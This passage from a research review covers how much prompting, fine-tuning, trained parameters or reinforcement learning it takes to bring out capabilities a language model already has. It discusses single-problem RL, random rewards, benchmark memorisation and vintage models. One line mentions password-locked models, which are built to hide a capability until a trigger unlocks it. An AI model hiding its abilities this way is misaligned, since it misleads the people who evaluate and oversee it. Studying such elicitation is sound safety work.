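Most models in these early experiments could read only a few thousand tokens at once. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples in a single prompt. With only a few examples, the model did much worse on reversed or meaningless sentiment labels than on ordinary ones, but the gap nearly closed when it was given many. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw may therefore reflect the models and prompt lengths of the time more than a permanent limit of prompting.

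A prompt that long can also hold a lot of new information. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The materials were a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences.

The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much the short strings of letters in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. As with the French–English dictionary, the vocabulary comes from the prompt, so the experiment does not elicit latent knowledge of Kalamang.

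In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences to test whether the model was applying the grammar rules. Almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani, which do appear in models' pretraining data.

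So a model may benefit little from reading that the verb comes last, and much more from seeing sentences in which it does. Recording the exposure in a trigger-exposure experiment as "one grammar book" would be misleading when a small part of the book produced nearly all of the improvement.

### Training ten to ten thousand parameters

Researchers can also limit how many parameters they train. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them could recover up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

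An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. If we use a logarithmic scale for the number of parameters, we can write such a curve as:

recovered share ÷ unrecovered share = (P ÷ P₅₀)ᵏ

Here P is the number of trained parameters, P₅₀ is the number that recovers half of the gap, and k sets how steep the curve is. As an invented example within the reported ranges, suppose 100 parameters recover half of the gap and 10,000 recover 95%. The ratio on the left rises from 1 to 19 over two tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 4.4, and k is about 0.64.

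| Trained parameters | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

On this curve, 900 more parameters raise the model from 50% to 81%, but going from 81% to 95% takes another 9,000. A figure for the number of parameters needed therefore means little without the share of the gap those parameters close.

Even 10,000 parameters are very few in a model with billions. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes and 10,000 take up 20 kilobytes. The 200 bytes are close to the size of the compressed prompts in the shortest programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found. The random seed that picked the parameters can pick them again, so there is no need to store a list of which ones to change.

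The reported numbers are upper bounds on the minimum. If a run with 100 trained parameters recovers half of the gap, the minimum for that recovery is at most 100, but it could be 30 or 5. A random selection of 100 parameters out of billions is unlikely to be the best one, and training may not find the best values for them. Proving that 30 are too few would require ruling out every choice of 30 parameters and every combination of values for them, which is not feasible.

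*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training randomly chosen parameters works on a range of pretrained models as long as the learning rate is right. A badly chosen rate could make a model seem to need far more trained parameters than it does. In the same experiments, training parameters scattered at random worked better than training whole columns, so the number of trained parameters doesn't fully describe the exposure.

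The logistic pattern held across subjects, task formats, model sizes and model families. It also held for reasoning models and when models could use more computing power to answer. So the result is unlikely to depend on one unusually easy task, though "up to 50%" describes the best cases.

The researchers explain, in simplified terms, that so few parameters can have such a large effect because each trained parameter helps to encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. At the elicitation thresholds that Donoway and colleagues report, 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, 100 parameters would have room for about 1 to 10 bits. If those thresholds apply to randomly chosen parameters, this agrees well with the few bits from a single example in *Bits That Count*.

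The 95% figure is harder to interpret. If full fine-tuning raised the ceiling by teaching the model something new, some of the thousands of extra parameters might be storing what it learned.

### Facts that a model half knows

With individual facts, researchers can measure how close a model was to the right answer before training. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recall the codes for 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of the signs of disease. The code for ataxia, or poor coordination, for example, is HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right code for only 22 terms when it always chose its most likely answer.

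The researchers also asked the model about each term 50 times, with normal randomness in its choice of words, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. Lucky guesses can explain few of these cases, because a model that picked at random from the catalogue's 18,961 codes would hit the right one within 50 attempts for only about two of the 800 terms.

The test is more likely to miss latent facts. If the model gives the right code 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all 50 answers will be wrong.

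They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA for 20 passes through the data. Each pass included five differently worded questions about every term.

| | Latent facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first correct answer | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of facts per pass, at pass 2 | 9.7% of facts per pass, at pass 4 |
| Learned by pass 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

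The latent facts needed about 15 presentations each, counting the different wordings, and the others needed about 57. Latent facts that the model had got right in at least five of the 50 attempts needed only one pass on average, while the other latent facts needed 3.4. The paper's discussion gives the final figures as 100% and 60%, but 98.4% and 69.7% fit better with its overall results, which imply that only about 7% of the facts were latent.

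Common facts might be both easier to learn and more likely to be latent, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature. A latent fact was still roughly 2.6 or 2.7 times as likely as another unlearned fact to be learned at any given point, averaged over the training. The number of diseases linked to a term in the catalogue also had a large effect. The researchers used only one set of training settings, and a different learning rate might change all these speeds.

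The model clearly learned latent facts faster, but the training examples contained the codes, so this was not elicitation alone. To avoid that problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they trained the model on 400 terms from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on 379 other terms that it had previously got wrong. It gave the right code for 22 of the 379 (5.8%) at some point during the 20 passes. Nearly all of these 22 were among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge. The training examples didn't contain their codes, so the model must already have had some information about them.

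However, the effect was fragile. A term counted as a success if the model got it right after any of the 20 passes. Of the 43 terms the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once, mostly ones that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning seems to have led the model to get some borderline facts right and others wrong. Counting only the new successes would make fine-tuning look much better at revealing knowledge than it was.

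### Answering in other languages

A mostly English model may understand a question in German and still reply in English, because nearly all of its fine-tuning examples were in English. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, found that fine-tuning on two or three languages was enough to make such models respond well in languages that the fine-tuning left out. The amount of a language they had seen in pretraining limited how well they responded in it.

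Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried even fewer examples in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. Adding 40 examples in other languages to an English fine-tuning set substantially improved how well a model followed instructions in those languages and in languages not in the fine-tuning set.

Forty examples can't contain the vocabulary and grammar of several languages, let alone of languages that don't appear in them. They most likely teach the model to answer in the language of the question and to use skills it has already practised in English. This is one of the more convincing natural cases of elicitation. But the 40 examples were added to a much larger English set, which taught the model to follow instructions, so they were only part of the exposure.

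### The amounts side by side

| Capability | Model | Unit of exposure | Amount | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a familiar classification task | GPT-3, 350 million parameters | Randomly labelled examples in the prompt | 8 | About 10 points above guessing | Pan and colleagues |
| Using numbers in place of labels | GPT-3, 175 billion; OPT, 66 billion | Examples in the prompt | 16 | Same score as with ordinary labels | Pan and colleagues |
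| Following reversed labels | text-davinci-002 | Examples in the prompt | 16 per label | Score on ordinary labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B | Worked solutions in fine-tuning | 20, used 50 times each | Score rose from 5.38% to 17.10% | Du and colleagues |
| Various tasks | Several model families | Trained parameters | 10–100 | Up to 50% of the gap | *Quantifying Elicitation* |
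| Various tasks | Several model families | Trained parameters | Thousands to tens of thousands | 95% of the gap | *Quantifying Elicitation* |
| Recalling a latent medical code | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Passes, with five wordings in each | 2.9 on average | First correct answer | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi |
| Recalling other medical codes | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Passes, with five wordings in each | 11.4 on average | First correct answer | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi |
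| Following instructions in other languages | A model fine-tuned mainly on English | Non-English fine-tuning examples | 40 | Substantial improvement | Shaham and colleagues |

These numbers don't give a sound ranking of the capabilities, because the units differ. Eight short reviews might total a few hundred tokens, whereas the 20 mathematical solutions totaled roughly 70,000. A trained parameter isn't data, and the examples needed to set it aren't included in its row.

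The experiments also use different standards for success. Scoring 10 points above guessing is a modest achievement, while recovering 95% of a gap is close to the best the model can do. In the mathematics experiment, nobody knows how much better the model could have done with ideal elicitation. The models also range from a version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters to one with 175 billion, and size alone changed the effect of examples in a prompt.

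The two rows for medical codes are the closest to a fair comparison because the model, training and test were the same. Even there, the latent facts may have been easier in ways the researchers' popularity measures didn't capture. To compare the units themselves, researchers would have to bring the same capability in the same model up to the same score by prompting, by fine-tuning on a few examples, and by training a few parameters.

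## Does reinforcement learning on one or a few problems reveal reasoning or teach it?

Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem seems mostly to reveal what a model can already do. The largest gains are in the Qwen2.5 models, and much of the improvement comes from getting the model to finish its answers in the required form. Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can also extend a model's abilities beyond what it could do before, but those experiments used many problems and rewarded only correct answers.

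### Training on one problem

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to a problem, often eight, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each problem and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.29 and each wrong one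 about −0.77. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 600 critiques, applied this method to one problem at a time in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and specialises in mathematics. After training on one geometry problem, the model scored 73.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, up from 36.0%. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

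The problem they studied most closely is to find how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The listed answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong; the correct value is about 12.7. Before training, the model could already nearly solve the problem, giving 12.7 in 57.8% of its 128 attempts. Training on this problem raised the model's MATH-500 score to 72.8%.

Training on one problem can still involve very large exposure. At each step, the model wrote 1,024 answers to the same question, or about 1.9 million over 1,860 steps. But the only outside information it received was the question, the number 12.8 and a mark for each answer, with no worked solution.

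Before step 100, the model was already solving the sail problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand more steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a separate part of the training that encouraged varied answers, so the model still made occasional mistakes it could learn from. By step 1,860, its written solutions to the sail problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to other problems were still readable.

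The researchers chose their problems by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. Most of the single problems they tried, including low-ranked ones, raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points, so a high rank wasn't needed for a gain that size. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong listed answer, which still raised the score by 18 points, and one that was too hard, which raised it by 9. The model almost never earned a reward on either.

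### How much of the gain comes from finishing the answer

If training helps even when the model earns almost no rewards, rewarding correct answers can't fully explain the gains. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding any answer that put a final result in a box, as the test requires, whether or not it was right. Training on the sail problem with this reward raised the MATH-500 score to 65.4%. So 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%, required no information about which answers were correct. Across the six tests, the share was about two thirds.

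The researchers call this format correction, but missing boxes don't fully explain the model's low starting score. When another model judged the answers without requiring a box, the score was still only 35.8%. About 40% of the original answers ended in repeated text, and many never reached a result. Rewarding boxed answers seems to have made the model finish its solutions more often.

Prompting alone produced much of the same improvement. The researchers put the sail problem in the prompt with a solution the model had written. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem. A worked solution about a sail doesn't supply geometry or number theory, so by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition the larger model already had most of the capability. The prompt was less effective on the 1.5-billion-parameter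 model, where it raised the score by 23 points, compared with 36.8 points from reinforcement learning.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. Training on all 1,209 problems raised its score only to 43.2%, so this model gained little from the method with either one problem or all of them.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked better than any naturally occurring one. A single problem can't contain much chemistry, so these gains probably come from a general change in how the model answers questions.

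### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several kinds of reward, including rewards assigned at random. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, on one problem only | 26.0 |
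| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, which carries no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The single-problem result was less than five points better. The wrong answers were ones the model itself had often given, so rewarding them may still have favoured fairly sensible reasoning.

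Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with more informative rewards, and OLMo2-7B only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also tried single-problem training on ten models, and it often failed outside the Qwen family. The large gains reported from single-problem training therefore don't establish a general finding about language models.

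### Habits, memorised problems and weak baselines

One explanation is that random rewards strengthen useful habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

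This habit explains only part of the gain. If every answer had contained code and these success rates had stayed the same, the score would have risen 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is about half of the 21.4 points gained with random rewards. The other half would need another cause, such as the model finishing more of its answers.

Random rewards can make a model's likely choices even more likely, although the pushes up and down might be expected to cancel out. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this bias to clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability in one round. If the limits are 80% and 120% of the old probability, a token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, so clipping stops only downward pushes, at 72%. A token that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

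Oertell, Zhan and colleagues showed a similar bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely to be chosen at the start, while a basic reinforcement-learning method behaved as expected.

The second explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

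*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. Random rewards also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on the 2025 AIME competition, which was held after the model's training data ended. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards other than those for correct answers changed its score on that competition by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

The third explanation is that the starting scores understated what the models could do. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the official chat format greatly lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it reached without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few examples in its prompt.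 A forum version of their critique, *Incorrect baseline evaluations*, reports several cases in which the trained model did worse than the properly tested original.

Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a rival view that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that strong models can benefit from random rewards even outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also argues that Qwen had not seen the training problems, but this doesn't address Wu and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the test problems.

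The explanations can all be partly true. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, a low starting score and memorised problems are enough to make the size of the gain unreliable. But random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so any real improvement from them must come from something the model already had.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) turns this into a method for testing checkpoints of OLMo-2. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the problem with random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. That instruction doesn't reveal correct answers, but it can indicate which skill to use. In another experiment, one checkpoint changed more than another after training on the same answers and random rewards, so what the model had learned beforehand also affected the result.

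### Counting success over many attempts

An average score can't show whether training made a model more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve or able to solve new ones. For this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an invented example, a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 40% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 95% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average for the two problems.

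| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the eighth. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample of n answers, where n is larger than k. If c of the n answers are correct, the estimate is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain no correct answer, so the estimated pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

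### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossover in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version.

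A model that gets 128 attempts at a problem may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The researchers found similar results in programming, where passing a full set of automatic tests by luck is very unlikely, and in questions about images. The starting models for those two kinds of task had already been through some fine-tuning, so those results concern only what reinforcement learning added.

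They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems that models could solve.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely in these models. The fall in pass@k is harder to interpret. If training lowers the success rate on a problem from 2% to 0.1%, pass@128 falls from 92% to 12%, even though the model can still solve the problem. The base model's advantage may also be hard to use, because someone has to pick the correct answer out of 128.

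Two later studies looked at which parts of an answer reinforcement learning changes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that it mainly re-ranks a small number of tokens at points where the model is uncertain, and that the base model already favoured the tokens that training promotes. A method that needs less computation, adjusting only those points and using the base model's own answers, matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics tests. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first 20 tokens of an answer, about one sentence, were enough to bring the base model close to the trained model's performance.

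### Reinforcement learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, limited how much the training could store. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model and builds fixed random adjustments from the strongest patterns in its weights. Training only sets how much of each adjustment to apply, and many layers can share the same setting. They measured the average score on six mathematics tests and used the score from training every parameter as the ceiling.

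| Model | Trained parameters | Score before | Score after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7% | 45.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3% | 50.1% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3% | 53.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 70% |

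Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That leaves almost no room for new mathematics, so the 7-billion-parameter model must already have had most of what it needed for the ten-point gain. This is stronger evidence than the single-problem result, because the limit applies to everything the model could retain from training. The exposure was still large, though, since the model trained on 8,523 problems and wrote about 200,000 answers.

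The paper's best-known result, 91% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 13 trained parameters, is harder to interpret. The text gives the model's starting score as 76%, but the results table gives 88.2%, so the gain was either 15 points or about three.

Supervised fine-tuning did worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that demonstrations make the model learn many irrelevant details of wording, whereas a reward reflects only whether the answer was correct. This may be why reinforcement learning needed 120 parameters to recover 95% of the gap on GSM8K, while the supervised experiments in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* needed thousands. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the ways of choosing parameters also differed.

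Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. The researchers tested only mathematics, and they acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Most of their models had also received instruction training before the experiment, so some of the latent ability may have come from that training.

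### The evidence that training can go further

Wu and colleagues ran one of the better experiments supporting the view that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic problems of any length, which Qwen could not have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what they took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

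This result is compatible with sharpening at the level of individual steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 70% of the time. It will solve a 20-step problem only 0.08% of the time, and even with 128 attempts it has less than a 10% chance of solving it at least once. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will solve 67% of the 20-step problems on the first attempt. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve most problems of a length it almost never solved before. Whether that counts as a new capability depends on whether we mean the ability to do each step or the whole calculation.

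On the hardest problems, ordinary reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reinforce, as with the password-locked models that wrote random text. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that arranging the training in stages, as a curriculum, can overcome this. It sensibly proposes testing whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model failed to solve with the same large number of attempts, since a rise in pass@1 would not be enough.

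Researchers rarely know everything that went into the pretraining of widely used models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by training models on artificial reasoning tasks built from known basic operations. In these models, reinforcement learning could extend a skill well beyond where the model had practised it, but it could carry the skill into a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. Adding a stage of further training between pretraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone, with the same total computing power.

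## What happens when pretraining held little or nothing of the capability?

When pretraining leaves a capability out, a few examples are rarely enough to produce it. A small model may need dozens of examples to handle even the number zero in simple sums. The number of examples needed tends to fall gradually as pretraining goes on, with no single point at which it drops from thousands to one.

Researchers study this by pretraining a model from scratch on text with certain material removed, or by testing checkpoints from partway through pretraining. With either method, they know more about what the model has already seen than they would with a finished commercial model.

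### Arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model that had learned arithmetic without zero could work out how zero behaves. They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text without digits or mathematical symbols. Their program turned numbers below a million into words, so "100%" became "one hundred percent". It then discarded any document that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", which left 45.1% of the documents.

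Next they trained the model on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit terms, such as 4+9−8+8=13. Zero was never a term or the whole answer in these sums, but it was in every test problem, such as 3−3=0 or 2+6+0=8. The model had still seen the symbol in training, because it appeared in answers like 10 and made up 2.5% of the tokens the model learned to produce.

Without any examples of zero as a number, every model failed on problems involving zero, and accuracy never began to improve over 50,000 training steps. Models pretrained on unfiltered text failed too, as did models with no pretraining.

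Two open models with about a billion parameters each also failed, although they had seen ordinary arithmetic in pretraining. The researchers gave them new symbols for the digits and signs, so they had to learn the notation from the sums. Both had almost certainly seen zero in its usual notation, but after 10,000 sums without it, they still did not connect the new symbol for zero with what they had learned. This looks more like a failure to elicit a capability than evidence that the capability was missing.

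The GPT-2-sized model's mistakes show how it handled the gap. In one run, when the correct answer was 0, 59% of its wrong answers were −1. When 0 was one of the terms, about three quarters of its wrong answers would have been correct if the 0 had been a 4 or a 5.

In a second experiment, between 1 and 1,024 of the 10,000 training sums included zero. The model went through the whole set about 160 times. With 64 zero examples, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. A model without pretraining always needed more zero examples to reach the same accuracy. On average, pretraining cut the number needed by 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.2% to 55.9% over five runs. When the researchers wrote the answers backwards, the pretrained model did better with most numbers of zero examples, but not all.

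Halving the number of examples is a modest reduction. In Donoway and colleagues' experiments, first teaching a model a component skill cut the information it needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Information and number of examples are different units, but a model with a latent grasp of the concept of zero should probably have needed far fewer than 64 examples.

It is also unclear why pretraining reduced the amount of training needed. The filter removed digits and symbols but not the words "zero" and "nothing", so the model may have used what it had learned about those words. Or pretraining on any structured data might have made the network quicker to train. Zeng and colleagues did not run the second experiment on a model pretrained on unfiltered text, which would have shown how much difference the missing digits made.

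When the researchers withheld each of the other digits in turn, the models did best without 4, 5 or 6 and worst without 0 or 9. In base 8, where the digits stop at 7, the hardest were 0 and 7. The models seem to treat a missing digit like its neighbours. When 5 was missing, about 80% of the errors on problems containing it were consistent with reading it as a 6. That is a small mistake, but the models have no equally close guess for a number at the edge of what they have seen.

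### Programming for a model from 1930

"Vintage" language models, trained only on historical text, make a larger gap possible. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model called talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It also describes a "modern twin" of the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computing power.

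A series of vintage and modern models received some Python functions as examples in the prompt, followed by problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, although they slowly improved with scale. All of the vintage models' correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

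In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that moved every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write one that moved them back. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a one-character change is weak evidence when a model gets 100 attempts.

In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm, a user of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, reports a test with much more exposure. The user fine-tuned talkie and its modern twin on 100,000 records of software-engineering work, then tested both on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects. Talkie solved 4.48% of the problems and its modern twin solved 5.75%.

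The two scores differ by 1.27 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points estimated from the variation between repeated tests, so the difference could be chance. If the scores are taken at face value, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples nearly made up for the absence of code in pretraining. But both scores are so low that a real difference would be hard to see. If the modern twin had a latent ability to program, its advantage should have been clearest after perhaps 100 examples, and there are no scores for smaller amounts of fine-tuning.

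Vintage models also learn from text with many errors, because software has to transcribe the old books and newspapers from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A vintage model might therefore need more examples than its twin even for a skill that people had in 1930.

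Models with a series of cut-off dates would allow a better comparison. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such series, including Ranke-4B, whose cut-offs range from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers could choose something that first appeared in a known year and see whether the number of examples needed falls in models with later cut-offs.

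Programming languages rare in modern training data offer another test. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,633 programs in Form, a language for scientific calculations, beat a 756-billion-parameter model by more than 20 points. The larger model had only 6,000 characters of documentation in its prompt. The paper attributes the result to Form's absence from pretraining, but this is hard to establish for a language in public use for decades. The two models also received very different kinds and amounts of help, so the comparison doesn't show how many examples the larger model would have needed.

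Filtering pretraining data may matter most for hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models that had never learned the material withstood over ten times as much retraining as models in which developers had only suppressed it.

### Predicting a capability from weaker models

Developers also want to know when a capability their current models lack will appear. On some tests, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale and then start to improve, which researchers call emergence.

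Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict that point by fine-tuning models that had not reached it. They ranked checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters by pretraining loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss got similar test scores, both before and after fine-tuning.

They describe the scores with a line that is flat at first and then slopes upwards:

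score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the steepness of the slope. E is the loss at which the model starts to do better than guessing. Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models can start to succeed, and more fine-tuning data raises it further. With D examples, the formula for the shift is:

E(D) = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

The researchers estimate k, α and C from many fine-tuning runs, then extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

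In a hypothetical example with α = 1, every tenfold increase in data raises E by 0.12. The table shows the highest loss at which a model would do better than guessing.

| Examples | Highest loss at which the model beats guessing |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.28 |
| 500 | 2.16 |
| 50 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 1.92 |

Researchers who had measured only the first two rows could extend the line to the last one. They would predict that five examples in a prompt will be enough once a model's loss falls to 1.92, even if no existing model has a loss that low.

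Snell and colleagues fitted their formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which still scored close to guessing, and checked it against the larger models. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the best of the small checkpoints to see how early they could still predict successfully. On MMLU, the first model to beat guessing had taken 4.3 times as much computing power to train as the models needed for a successful prediction. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

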